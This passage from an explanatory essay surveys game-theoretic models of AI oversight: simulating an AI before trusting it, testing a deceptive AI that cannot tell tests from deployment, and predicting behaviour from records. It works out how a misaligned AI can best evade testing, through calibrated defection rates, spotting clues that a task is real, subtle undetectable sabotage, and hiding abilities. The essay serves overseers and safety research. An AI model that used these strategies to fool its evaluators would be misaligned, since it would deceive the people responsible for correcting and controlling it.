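Now let s be the probability that Alice simulates. An honest AI earns Bobble \$25,000 whether she simulates or not, while a defecting AI earns \$150,000 if she trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates. Bobble will mix the two only if

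$$25 = 150(1-s)$$

so Alice trusts blindly 1/6 of the time and simulates 5/6 of the time. Nobody has to roll dice for this to make sense. If there were many firms like Bobble and many clients like Alice, 7% of the firms could be dishonest and a sixth of the clients careless.

Compared with walking out, Alice gains \$16,250 on average and Bobble gains \$25,000. Bobble would make the same amount if it were always honest and Alice always trusted it, so Alice bears the whole cost of the distrust. She would also gain \$25,000 in that case, which is \$8,750 more than she does now. Of that difference, she spends \$5,833 on simulations, misses \$1,750 in profit when Bobble's AI turns out to be dishonest, and loses only \$1,167 to thefts, which happen about 1.2% of the time.

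### The equilibrium in which Alice still walks out

The simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose Alice believes that Bobble's AI is almost certain to defect. If she pays for a simulation, she will probably learn that she should walk out, which she could have done without paying. At a price of \$7,000, simulating is worth less than walking out whenever she puts the chance of defection above 72%. Bobble gains nothing by switching to an honest AI if Alice is going to leave without running the simulation. So if Alice expects the AI to defect and Bobble expects her to leave, neither has a reason to change.

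Making the simulation free would not remove this equilibrium, because Alice has nothing to learn about an AI that she is sure will defect. But if Bobble paid her to simulate, she would always do so, and Bobble would then always want its AI to cooperate. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, doubt that a supplier could achieve this in practice, because however much it paid, the client would be tempted to do a less thorough analysis and keep some of the money.

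### What happens as simulation gets cheaper

In the cooperative equilibrium, the defection rate is the price of a simulation divided by the \$100,000 that Alice stands to lose.

| Price of a simulation | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice's gain | Bobble's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | \$23,750 | \$25,000 |
| \$7,000 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | \$16,250 | \$25,000 |
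| \$15,000 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | \$6,250 | \$25,000 |
| Over \$20,000 | – | Never | \$0 | \$0 |

Alice doesn't simulate more often when it costs a seventh as much. How often she simulates has to balance Bobble's temptation to defect against its honest earnings, and neither depends on what she pays her programmer. If she simulated more than 5/6 of the time, Bobble would stop defecting altogether, and she would then have no reason to simulate. The lower price benefits her because simulating is worth its cost even when Bobble is dishonest less often.

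Bobble would need to simulate less often if an honest AI earned her more. If it brought her \$50,000 instead of \$25,000, and the theft was still worth \$150,000, she would only need to simulate two thirds of the time. If a supplier's clients begin to inspect less often, an overseer therefore can't conclude that they have become complacent, since honesty may have become more profitable.

If simulation costs more than \$20,000, it cannot support any cooperation. Simulating would be worthwhile only if Bobble defected more than 20% of the time, and at that rate Alice would rather walk out than trust it blindly.

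### Games in which simulation helps, and games in which it does harm

Alice and Bobble both gain because only mistrust keeps them from cooperating. Kovařík and colleagues define a "generalized trust game" as one in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could first publicly commit to a single action. They prove that in these games, apart from some with tied payoffs, simulation always creates an equilibrium that both players strictly prefer to every equilibrium without it, provided that simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

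The result doesn't extend to games in general. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and simulation can only help the simulator. Suppose two people each pick a number, and the first wins if the numbers match while the second wins if they differ. The first would want to simulate the second, and the second would want to prevent it.

Sometimes simulation benefits only the player being simulated. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which, without simulation, that player has one move that is better for him whatever the other player does. She takes advantage of this and gets 2, while he gets 1. When she can simulate him for free, a second equilibrium appears in which he makes his other move, confident that she will see it and adapt, and he gets 2 while she gets 1. In that equilibrium, she is worse off for being able to simulate him, even though nobody forces her to do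 it, because her ability lets him commit to a move.

Simulation can also leave both players worse off when their cooperation depends on privacy. Suppose Alice invites Bob to join a business that will earn each of them 100, and Bob will keep his share in an account with a four-letter password. Alice could try to guess the password and steal his money, but the odds are 456,975 to 1 against her and a wrong guess would send her to prison, so they cooperate. If she could easily simulate Bob choosing his password, she would learn it and steal the money. Bob would foresee this and decline to join, so neither of them would earn the 100.

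In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, both players benefit only if simulation is neither free nor too expensive. Bob can choose an honest joint project or a guessing game that is rigged in his favour. If Alice can't simulate him, he will pick the rigged game, so she stays away. If simulating him is free, she will steal his password in the joint project, so he stays away. The example sets the cost of simulation at 101, just above the 100 that Alice could gain by stealing. She then has no reason to simulate Bob just to steal from him, but she still has reason to do it to avoid the rigged game. She simulates a quarter of the time, he almost always picks the joint project, and their average payoffs are about 100 and 75.

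It would therefore be good to know which kind of game clients are in before giving them the means to simulate an AI. Kovařík and colleagues prove that no fast method is likely to tell, for every game, whether simulation will help. Telling is much easier if simulation takes few resources and the payoffs contain no ties or other special relations. In a later position paper on AI testing, Kovařík and colleagues recommend using game-theoretic analysis to scrutinise evaluation-based safety cases, which are arguments from test results that a system is safe enough to use.

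Even in a pure trust game, Alice has to simulate the right AI. Bobble might give her fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. An honest firm might refuse to share its code because it contains trade secrets. And an AI that can distinguish the sandbox from Alice's real bank account could cooperate in the sandbox and defect when handling the real account.

### When the simulation is sometimes wrong

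Kovařík and colleagues assume a perfectly reliable simulation. The illustrative calculation below keeps their payoffs but drops that assumption. In it, the simulation gives the right verdict with probability q, whether the AI is honest or dishonest, and Alice trusts the AI only if the verdict is favourable.

Start with the most cautious client, who always simulates. An AI that cooperates will pass with probability q and earn Bobble \$25,000 when it does. One that defects will pass with probability 1 − q and earn \$150,000. Honesty pays only if

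$$25q > 150(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{q}{1-q} > 6$$

which requires q to be above 6/7, or about 85.7%. Below this, Bobble does better to defect even though Alice checks every time. With a simulation that is right 80% of the time, an honest AI would bring in \$20,000 on average and a dishonest one \$30,000. Alice foresees this and walks out, and reducing the price of the simulation would not change her mind, because the price doesn't enter into Bobble's calculation.

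The figure of 6/7 comes from the hitchhiker's odds condition, where V/(V − c) is now 150/25, or 6. Alice needs a much more accurate judge than the driver did because she asks Bobble to give up a far larger share, \$125,000 of a possible \$150,000. She could also reduce the temptation. If her bank limited withdrawals so that the AI could take only \$50,000, an accuracy of just over two thirds would be enough.

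When q is above 6/7, a cooperative equilibrium exists again, and Alice sometimes trusts blindly. Blind trust is worth 25(1 − d) − 100d to her, as before. Simulating is now worth

$$25q(1-d) - 100(1-q)d - 7$$

because some honest AIs fail and some dishonest ones pass. Setting the two equal gives the defection rate

$$d = \frac{25(1-q) + 7}{100q + 25(1-q)}$$

and making Bobble indifferent in the same way gives s = 5/(7q − 1) for how often she simulates.

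| Accuracy (q) | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice's gain | Bobble's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | – | Never | \$0 | \$0 |
| 90% | 10.3% | 94% | \$12,200 | \$22,600 |
| 95% | 8.6% | 88% | \$14,300 | \$23,900 |
| 99% | 7.3% | 84% | \$15,900 | \$24,800 |
| 100% | 7.0% | 83% | \$16,250 | \$25,000 |

A less accurate simulation makes Alice simulate more often, because errors affect Bobble's chance of defecting undetected. Raising its price doesn't have this effect. Bobble also loses money now, since the simulation wrongly flags some of its honest AIs. A free simulation no longer eliminates defection. At 90% accuracy, Bobble would still defect 2.7% of the time, because Alice would sometimes ignore the simulation to avoid losing a profitable assistant to a false alarm.

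The assumption of equal accuracy matters again here. Bobble stays honest only if honest AIs pass more than six times as often as dishonest ones. A strict simulation that passes 60% of honest AIs and 5% of dishonest ones meets this condition, with a ratio of 12. A lenient one that passes 99% and 20% fails it, with a ratio of just under 5. Yet if half the AIs were dishonest, the lenient simulation would give the right verdict 89.5% of the time and the strict one only 77.5%. If Alice chose a programmer by overall accuracy, she could easily hire the one whose simulation gives Bobble a reason to rob her.

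Bobble also decides what kind of dishonest AI to build, and will look for the design that the simulation is worst at catching. Alice therefore needs to know how often that design would pass, and she can't learn this by measuring her simulation's accuracy on ordinary dishonest AIs. A second simulation would help if its errors were independent of the first's. Two favourable verdicts at 80% accuracy would give odds of 16 to 1, well above the 6 to 1 she needs. But if the AI passes because it can tell that it is in a sandbox, it will probably pass in the same sandbox twice.

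### AIs that randomize unpredictably

Even a perfect simulation may not reveal what an AI will do, because the AI can make its choices partly at random. Alice will see its exact choice if she can run the simulation with the same random numbers the AI will use later. If those numbers come from a source she can't reproduce, such as a physical device, she can learn at most the probability of each choice.

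Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Bob enters an AI that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A simulation that reproduces the AI's random numbers would let Alice win every game, but one that reveals only the probabilities wouldn't help her. If Bob instead picks at random among three AIs, each of which always plays a different throw, either kind of simulation lets her win, because the randomness is in Bob's choice of an AI rather than inside the AI.

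A simulation that reveals less is sometimes better. In the password example, Bob's AI could generate the password at random, and a simulation that gave Alice only probabilities would not help her steal. The 2024 paper proves that in some games this weaker kind of simulation benefits both players and the stronger kind doesn't.

However, the weaker kind doesn't help at all in a simple trust game. The 2024 paper uses slightly different payoffs. Alice can lend \$100,000 to Bob, whose AI will act for him. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bob each make \$20,000, and if it defects, Bob takes the whole \$100,000. A simulation costs \$2,000 and reveals how often the AI will cooperate.

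Bob might begin with an AI that always cooperates. If he replaced it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, Alice would still trust it after simulating it, since she would still expect a profit. The same is true at 95% and 90%. He can lower the rate to 83.3%, where her expected gain from trusting falls to zero. At that rate he makes about \$33,300 on average, compared with \$20,000 from an AI that always cooperates.

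At 85%, Alice would still have recovered the \$2,000 she spent on the simulation. But she has already spent it by the time she decides whether to trust the AI, so she will trust anything above 83.3%. Bob knows this and builds an AI that only just meets that standard. Alice can see that even a simulation that makes no mistakes would never repay its cost, so she stops buying them. Bob then has no reason to have his AI cooperate at all, and Alice walks out, as she would have done if simulation had never been possible.

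The 2024 paper extends this result to every game in which the simulated player, Bob, sees the simulator's move before making his own, as long as he never picks a response when another would be better for both players. The trust game belongs to this class because the AI acts only if Alice has trusted it. Bob can then make Alice's best option worth no more than she could have secured without him, and she won't pay to simulate him.

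Alice does better if she has an option between trusting Bob completely and walking out. In the paper's example, she can secretly register her business in a place with higher taxes but more secure banks. This halves the profit from an honest AI and cuts the amount a dishonest one can steal by three quarters. The payoffs are again in thousands of dollars.

| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
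|---|---|---|---|
| AI cooperates | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| AI defects | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Bob can reason as before, but now he has to stop earlier. Let x be the rate at which his AI cooperates. Alice prefers full to partial trust when

$$20x - 100(1-x) > 10x - 25(1-x)$$

which holds when x is above 75/85, or about 88.2%. If the AI cooperates any less often, she will switch to partial trust and Bob will make less money. So an AI that cooperates 88.2% of the time is the best he can offer to a client who simulates it, and at this rate she expects to gain about \$5,900 before paying for the simulation.

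This is enough to support cooperation. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually offers the 88.2% AI and sometimes one that always defects, while Alice either simulates the AI first or gives it partial trust without simulating. These payoffs imply that Bob offers the always-defecting AI 8% of the time and Alice simulates 31% of the time. On average, she gains about \$3,400 and he gains about \$17,200. This arrangement is much less comfortable for her than the one with Bobble. Bob's AI defects almost 19% of the time overall, and even when she has simulated it and decided to trust it fully, she knows it has about a 12% chance of robbing her.

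Partial trust helps only if it offers Alice a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. In the example, she stands to gain 10 or lose 25 under partial trust, and to gain 20 or lose 100 under full trust. If she instead lent Bob half as much, she would stand to gain 10 or lose 50, the same ratio as full trust, and he could again reduce the cooperation rate to 83.3%. The paper also requires that Bob gain enough from full trust to want to keep it.

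Alice must also keep her choice secret from the AI. If the AI could tell that she trusted it only partially, Bob could have it defect whenever she did. Partial trust would then be worthless to her, and Bob could once again offer an AI that cooperates 83.3% of the time when she trusts it fully.

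## An AI that cannot tell a test from the real task

Alice could rely on her simulation because the AI either couldn't tell that it was in a sandbox or couldn't act on that knowledge. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) work out what an overseer can achieve by keeping a strategic AI uncertain about whether its current task is real. Unlike Alice's simulation, their overseer's tests use none of her resources, so she can run a great many.

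### The deceptive alignment game

Chen and colleagues call their model the deceptive alignment game, after the worry that a misaligned AI will pretend to be aligned until somebody deploys it. The AI is either aligned or misaligned, and the overseer knows only the base rate. The real task offers a good action and a bad one. The overseer first runs N tests that present the same choice but have no consequences outside the test. She then deploys or rejects the AI according to a rule based on the results. If she deploys it, it makes the choice once more, for real. She can't punish the AI or limit its options in deployment.

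Everybody gets 0 if she rejects the AI. If she deploys it, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Overseer | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | G | G | −1 |
| Bad action | −1 | −1 | R |

G is the overseer's gain from a good action relative to the harm of a bad one. R is the misaligned AI's gain from the bad action relative to its loss from the good one. To study a worst case, Chen and colleagues assume that this AI would rather not be deployed than be deployed and behave well.

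The tests are worthless if the AI remembers them and knows how many there will be, because it can behave well in all of them and then misbehave in the real task. The overseer therefore gives it imperfect recall, meaning it can't remember earlier runs. She can run several copies with identical memories, or reset the AI to the same state before each run. If the tests also look exactly like the real task, the AI faces the same situation every time. It knows the number of tests and the rule, but not which run it is in. It can only choose a single probability p of acting well, which applies to every test and to the real task.

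### Screening and disciplining

Suppose the overseer deploys the AI only if it acts well in every test. An aligned AI will always act well. A misaligned AI gains nothing from always acting badly, since it will never reach deployment, and if it always acts well it will reach deployment only to lose 1. It does better to act well some of the time. It passes all the tests with probability p to the power of N, and can then expect R − (R + 1)p from the real task, so it maximises

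$$p^N\,[R - (R+1)p]$$

and the best value is

$$p^* = \frac{N}{N+1} \cdot \frac{R}{R+1}$$

With R = 3 and a single test, the AI should act well 37.5% of the time. It has no reason to depart from this plan in the middle of a run, because acting well and acting badly have the same expected value. The AI always faces the test but reaches the real task only 37.5% of the time, so it should think there is an 8/11 chance that the present task is the test. If it acts well in the test, it can expect 3 − 4 × 0.375 = 1.5 from the real task that follows. If it acts well in the real task, it loses 1. The expected value of acting well is therefore 8/11 × 1.5 − 3/11 × 1 = 9/11. Acting badly gains nothing in the test and 3 in the real task, so its expected value is 3/11 × 3 = 9/11.

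Whether an agent with imperfect recall keeps to its plan depends on how it estimates where it is and on whether it reasons causally or evidentially. The calculation above is for a causal reasoner that weights each occasion by the chance of reaching it. Chen and colleagues note that an evidential reasoner can also keep to the plan, but only if it estimates its position differently. They assume that the AI is consistent in one of these ways.

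The formula gives these results for R = 3.

| Number of tests | AI acts well each time | AI passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 68% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 71% | 0.1% |

The last column shows screening, which means finding misaligned AIs before deployment. The middle column shows disciplining, which means making a misaligned AI behave well more often because it may be in a test. More tests make the AI more careful, and so harder to catch in each one, but they also give the overseer more chances to catch it. Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect is always larger. As the number of tests grows, screening becomes almost perfect. The share of the time that the AI behaves well stays below R/(R + 1), here three quarters, because an AI that behaved any better would lose more from deployment than it gained.

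Whether the overseer should try to reject every misaligned AI depends on how well such an AI would behave. If it acts well with probability p, deploying it is worth pG − (1 − p) to her, so she gains when p is above 1/(G + 1). The misaligned AI gains as long as p is below R/(R + 1). Some value of p suits both of them only if

$$\frac{R}{R+1} > \frac{1}{G+1}, \quad \text{or} \quad R > \frac{1}{G}$$

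When R is at or below 1/G, the best the overseer can hope for is to screen out every misaligned AI. When R is higher, she can do better by deploying misaligned AIs and disciplining them.

With G = 1 and R = 3, she needs an AI to act well at least half the time, and the misaligned AI is willing to do so up to three quarters of the time. Rejecting an AI for a single bad result is too strict, so she could instead deploy any AI that acts well in at least 70% of its tests. If she runs enough tests, an AI will almost certainly pass if it acts well more often than this and fail if it acts well less often, so a misaligned AI will act well just over 70% of the time. As she adds tests, she can move the cut-off closer to 75%. If half of all AIs are misaligned, her average payoff then approaches 0.75 per AI, compared with 0.5 if she identified and rejected every misaligned AI and 0 if she deployed every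 AI untested.

She would thus be choosing to deploy an AI that misbehaves a quarter of the time. This makes sense only because, with G = 1, a bad action does no more harm than a good action does good. If a bad action did a hundred times as much harm, she would need good behaviour more than 99% of the time, and a misaligned AI would behave that well only if R were above 100. For the most dangerous tasks, then, she will usually have to rely on screening.

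A less hostile AI would be much easier to manage. Suppose a misaligned AI would rather behave well in deployment than not be deployed, and values the good action at 1 and the bad one at 3. Two tests would then be enough to make it behave well every time. If it valued the bad action at 100, the overseer would need 99 tests. She would never learn that the AI was misaligned, but the AI would do her no harm.

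### If the overseer cannot commit to a rule

These results assume that the overseer announces a number of tests and a rule, and keeps to them. With G = 1 and R = 3, she will be tempted to break the 70% rule if a misaligned AI that acts well just over 70% of the time has an unlucky run and fails. She knows from its bad actions that it is misaligned, but it still behaves well more than half the time, so she would gain by deploying it anyway. If the AI expects her to do this, it has no reason to behave well at all.

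If the overseer cannot commit, a misaligned AI in equilibrium acts well exactly half the time, which makes her indifferent between deploying and rejecting it. She can achieve this by running two tests and deploying only an AI that passes both. She then gets 0.5 on average, the same as if she could identify every misaligned AI, and Chen and colleagues show that no equilibrium gives her more. When screening is best and she can run enough tests, she loses almost nothing by being unable to commit, because she wants to reject any AI that fails a test.

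An overseer who can't make the AI forget might run a random number of tests so that it can't be sure which task is real. Suppose she picks a number from 0 to 99, each equally likely, runs that many tests, and deploys the AI if it behaves well in all of them. A misaligned AI knows when it is on its first task, and that this task has a 1% chance of being real. At that point, each later task also has a 1% chance of being the real one, and to reach it the AI would have to risk behaving well in the real task. So it misbehaves immediately, and she catches it 99 times out of 100. If she makes larger numbers more likely than smaller ones, she can also get it to wait, and Chen and colleagues show that she can then discipline it as well as she could with imperfect recall.

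However, she then has to act on whatever random number she draws. If she draws 0, she must deploy an untested AI, knowing that a misaligned one will certainly misbehave. She will want to break her rule unless she already thought the AI safe enough to deploy without tests.

The AI can reason backward from the last possible task. It would know that this task was real, so it would misbehave. Before that task, the overseer would have seen only good behaviour, which she would expect from either kind of AI, so she would refuse to deploy the AI. The previous task then becomes the last one that could be real, and the same argument applies to it. In the end she can do no better than decide from the base rate alone.

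If an overseer does try to commit, her commitment is also easier to keep when the AI has imperfect recall. At worst, she has to reject an AI that she would benefit from deploying, whereas with a random number of tests, she sometimes has to deploy one that she expects to misbehave.

### A coding assistant with 1,000 tests

Kovařík and colleagues apply a similar model to the coding assistant from their paper on AI testing. The company runs 1,000 tests and deploys the assistant only if it finds no vulnerable code. Customers then use it 10,000 times. In their simplest calculation, which assumes a fixed defection rate of 1%, the odds of misalignment after a clean record are below 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant did pass the tests, it would create about 100 vulnerabilities.

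Suppose the misaligned assistant chooses its own rate of defection and can't distinguish tests from real use. It gets 1 for each vulnerability it creates in deployment, and nothing for secure code or for not being deployed. Its best plan is to defect about once in 1,000 inputs. It then has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it creates about 10 vulnerabilities in deployment. If the company started with even odds that the assistant is misaligned, a clean test record would still leave a 27% chance that it is.

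Ten times as many tests would reduce the number of vulnerabilities from 10 to 1, but the assistant would still pass 37% of the time. In the earlier table, by contrast, more tests made a misaligned AI far less likely to pass. The difference is that behaving well was a loss to that AI, whereas the assistant neither gains nor loses by writing secure code. The formula of Kovařík and colleagues allows for other cases. If u is what the assistant gets from a piece of secure code, and it is small enough for the assistant to defect at all, the best rate of defection is

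$$1 - \frac{1}{1-u} \cdot \frac{N}{N+1}$$

With 1,000 tests, small changes in u make a great difference.

| Value of secure code (u) | Assistant defects | Passes every test | Vulnerabilities if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.1% of the time | 1 time in 57,000 | 109 |
| −0.001 | 0.2% | 14% | 20 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| 0.001 or more | Never | Always | 0 |

If the assistant values a piece of secure code even a thousandth as much as a vulnerability, it will never defect, but if it dislikes writing secure code a hundredth as much as it values a vulnerability, it will almost certainly fail. Nobody could measure an AI's preferences this finely, so the 37% is better read as an illustration than as an estimate for any real assistant.

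### Clues that reveal a test or the real task

All these figures are for an assistant that never knows whether it is being tested. If it always knows, the company learns nothing about its alignment from the tests.

To study cases in between, Kovařík and colleagues use a model from the appendix to the 2024 paper, in which a task contains either a decisive clue or no clue. A misaligned AI complies if a clue shows that the task is a test, and defects if a clue shows that it is real. Without a clue, the AI's best choice depends on how common each kind of clue is. If real tasks often contain a clue, the absence of one suggests a test, so the AI can comply and wait for a safer moment to defect. If tests usually contain a clue, the absence of one suggests that the task is real, and the AI may never get a better opportunity to defect.

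The table below applies the appendix's formula to the coding assistant, again with no gain or loss from secure code.

| Which tasks contain a clue | Passes every test | Vulnerabilities after 1,000 tests | Vulnerabilities after 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 10 | 1 |
| 99% of tests, no real tasks | 37% | 1,000 | 100 |
| No tests, 1% of real tasks | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| All tests and all real tasks | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

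An assistant that recognises 99% of tests does a lot of damage if it passes 1,000 tests, because only about ten of them could have caught it. The company can make up for this by running more tests. An assistant that recognises 1% of real tasks does less damage after 1,000 tests, but it behaves perfectly in every test, however many the company runs. The company would have to remove the clue that the assistant relies on from real tasks, or reproduce it in tests.

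A clue can be as simple as the date. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other firms' ink cartridges during testing but started rejecting them after a firmware update. HP had programmed the change to take effect several months later, so that testers were less likely to notice. Some clues may be impossible for a tester to reproduce. Srivastava (2026) shows in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that, under common cryptographic assumptions, someone with a secret key could trigger harmful behaviour in deployment that testers without the key would have no realistic chance of finding.

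The overseer does better if the clue occasionally appears in tests. For the AI with R = 3, suppose some feature appears in 90% of real tasks but only 1 in 1,000 tests. If the overseer runs 100 tests, a misaligned AI does best to misbehave only when it sees this feature. It passes about 90% of the time and then misbehaves in 90% of real tasks. If she runs 10,000 tests, it passes only about 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that screening becomes almost perfect with enough tests, provided everything the AI might see in deployment has at least some minimum chance of appearing in each test.

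An AI doesn't need to be strategic for rare conditions to cause trouble. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose developers test it mostly in good weather, and whose owner lives where it nearly always snows. If a fraction ε of tests contain snow, the number of tests needed for a probability of 1 − η of seeing snow at least once is about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

If it snows in 1 out of 1,000 tests of a self-driving car, the developers need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the car drive in snow at least once. They could test it in snow deliberately, but only if they think to do so.

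*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes removing the clues by using real tasks as the tests. Before the first task arrives, an auditor randomly picks which ones to examine and cryptographically seals the choice so that nobody can alter it. The auditor later examines the results, then reveals the choice. Because the tasks are ordinary work, an AI can't recognise them as tests unless it can observe the auditor's checks while deciding what to do. But the overseer has to deploy the AI to run the audit, so the method can't screen an AI before use, and any harm in the sampled tasks is real.

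### Harm that the overseer misses

Both models so far assume that the overseer notices every bad action in a test. Kovařík and colleagues relax this assumption by adding a third option, "pretend", in which the assistant does as much damage as it can without any risk of detection. It might write code that is secure but slightly harder to maintain, or leave a weakness that looks like an ordinary mistake. The company can't distinguish this from honest work. A misaligned assistant gains more by pretending than by complying, so it will never comply.

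The formula for the coding assistant applies here, with u now standing for the value of pretending. By that formula, the assistant will stop writing detectable vulnerabilities if it values subtle damage at least a thousandth as much as it values them. It will then pass all 1,000 tests and do subtle damage in all 10,000 uses. More tests will not help, and may push an assistant that still sometimes writes detectable vulnerabilities into doing only subtle damage. The company would do better to spend the money on examining each answer more closely.

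A misaligned AI can also choose which kind of task to misbehave in. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) extends the testing game to several kinds of task and several rounds of deployment. For example, a developer might test a language model on essays, code and emotional support. A misaligned model that gains most from sabotaging code may write perfect essays to reach deployment, even if it would gain a little by misbehaving in them. Its good record in essays then shows how much it wants to reach the code, so the developer shouldn't count that record as evidence of alignment.

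Chen and colleagues list three conditions a task must meet for their method to apply. The overseer must be able to simulate the task convincingly, the AI must care about the outcome only in deployment, and the overseer must be able to judge the AI's performance in the test. A proof of a mathematical conjecture is easy to judge because others can check it, but a plan for running a business over several years is hard to simulate and judge, and it might be worth much more. Chen and colleagues suspect that the most valuable tasks may often be the least suitable.

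### How far to trust these models

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sets out an informal version of the argument that tests will catch a misaligned AI. It proposes placing an AI in situations that would tempt a misaligned one to reveal itself, such as an apparent chance to copy itself to an outside server. The paper argues that such tests could provide moderately strong evidence if certain assumptions held, but that those assumptions had not yet been met. The game-theoretic models make it easier to see why the assumptions matter. If an AI meets such a temptation far more often in tests than in real use, the temptation itself is evidence that it is being tested.

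Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating results about a model as results about the world. In their example, a company sees vulnerabilities fall as it runs more tests, and concludes that it can reduce the harm as far as it likes by adding tests. This would be a mistake if the AI can do damage that the company fails to notice, or can sometimes be sure it is in deployment. They describe their models as basic illustrations, and think later ones should fit particular applications and draw on experiments with real AIs.

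The models leave out what happens after an AI fails its tests. The company will probably train another, and Chen and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI may be less disciplined if it expects the next one to share its aims. The models also assume that the AI finds its best strategy. Tewolde and colleagues note that this is very hard in general for an agent with imperfect recall. But in the testing problems small enough for them to check, simple methods that improve a strategy step by step found the best one, so an overseer shouldn't rely on the calculation being too hard for the AI.

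The models also limit the overseer to deploying the AI or rejecting it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) lets her choose how much the AI may do, based on an evaluation in which it can hide abilities but can't fake those it lacks. In the paper's simplified example, if more capable AIs are better aligned, she does as well as if she knew each AI's abilities and preferences, because capable AIs have no reason to hide abilities that get them wider permissions. If more capable AIs are worse aligned, she would like to restrict them most, so they pretend to be weak. The evaluation is then useless, and she can do no better than give every AI the same permissions.

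Some critics object that a very capable AI will usually find some clue that it is being tested, so tests will give developers a false sense of safety and then fail when they matter most. Kovařík and colleagues take this objection seriously but think the evidence for it is far from conclusive. More capable AIs will be better at recognising tests, but they will also help developers write more realistic ones, and nobody knows which ability will grow faster. Antivirus companies have been in a similar contest for years. They set up decoy computers to attract viruses, virus writers design viruses that detect the decoys, and the companies build better decoys.

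The calculations with clues partly support the objection. A patient AI needs to notice only one feature of real use that the developer failed to reproduce in tests. The coding assistant that recognised 1% of real tasks passed every test without recognising any of them as tests, so how often current models recognise tests doesn't settle the matter. A developer can also restrict what the AI sees in deployment to the kinds of input it saw in tests. This might be practical for an assistant that receives one file of code at a time, but it would be much harder for an agent that reads the news.

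## Inferring future choices from past behaviour

Chen and colleagues' overseer could reset the AI and test it as often as she liked. A hospital that uses another company's AI model, or a regulator investigating such a model, may have no copy to run, only a record of the situations the AI faced, the choices it made and the results. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much we can infer from such a record about what the AI will do when conditions change.

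This approach assumes that the AI acts as if it had a causal model of the world. The model contains variables, such as blood pressure, treatment and recovery, and a rule for each variable that sets its value from its causes and unobserved background factors. The AI uses the model to calculate the expected utility of each choice, meaning its probability-weighted average payoff, and picks the one with the highest.

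The overseer observes the AI in one environment, and then the environment shifts. In the simplest shift, something fixes a variable at one value, as when a drug keeps every patient's blood pressure high. The AI knows about the shift, so it changes the rule for that variable in its model, keeps the other rules and chooses again. A change in what users ask for can also be a shift, though usually a less simple one.

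The overseer can't see the AI's model, so she needs assumptions to connect it to the record. The main one is "grounding", which means the AI's model correctly predicts the effects of every choice in the recorded environment. This is plausible if the AI learned by trial and error in that environment. She must also know what the AI is trying to achieve and see how well it succeeds. The record must be large enough to rule out flukes, and the AI must have tried every choice at least occasionally in every kind of situation.

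### A medical AI in a new environment

In the main example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. The hospital is considering using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at the high level. The table shows what the overseer knows from the record, followed by two models the AI might have.

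| | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|
| Record: high blood pressure (40% of patients) | 100% | 50% |
| Record: normal blood pressure (60% of patients) | 33% | 33% |
| Everyone takes the drug, according to Model 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Everyone takes the drug, according to Model 2 | 40% | 80% |

The record isn't enough to predict whether the AI will choose A or B. A did better for patients with high blood pressure, but those patients had it without the drug, and they may differ in other ways from patients whose blood pressure is high because of the drug. The record doesn't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment if a drug raised their blood pressure. Models 1 and 2 both reproduce the record exactly but make different predictions for these patients, so an AI with Model 1 would choose A and an AI with Model 2 would choose B.

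The preference gap between two choices is the expected utility of one minus that of the other, according to the AI's model. The gap between A and B is 0.6 in Model 1 and −0.4 in Model 2. The overseer can rule out a choice if some other choice has higher expected utility in every model that fits the record. An AI is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the overseer can rule out at least one of its choices, and *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, the two are equivalent. If an AI had twenty possible actions, weak predictability might be enough, provided the overseer could rule out the dangerous ones.

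To find out whether she can rule out a choice d\*, she compares it with another choice d on the worst assumptions for d. Outcomes run from 0 to 1. For each choice, let a be the share of cases in which both the new condition and the circumstances she is interested in already held, m the average outcome in those cases, and u the share in which the new condition did not hold. She can rule out d\* if and only if, for some d,

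$$\frac{m_d\,a_d}{a_d+u_d}-\frac{m_{d^*}\,a_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{a_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}>0$$

The left side is the lowest preference gap that fits the record. It assumes that in all the unseen cases, d would have had the worst possible outcome and d\* the best. If she is forecasting for patients in general, a and u add up to 1 and the denominators disappear. The lowest gap between A and B is then

$$1 \times 0.4-(0.5 \times 0.4+0.6)=-0.4$$

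and the lowest gap between B and A is −0.8. Neither is above zero, so she can't rule out either treatment.

The formula also shows that she could have ruled out B if more than two thirds of the patients in the record had high blood pressure. A did better than B by 0.5 among those patients, so if p is their share, 0.5p must be greater than 1 − p. Even if A had cured all of them and B none, their share would have had to be more than half.

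The range is wider if she knows less about the AI or the shift. A lowest gap of −1 means the record gives her no information.

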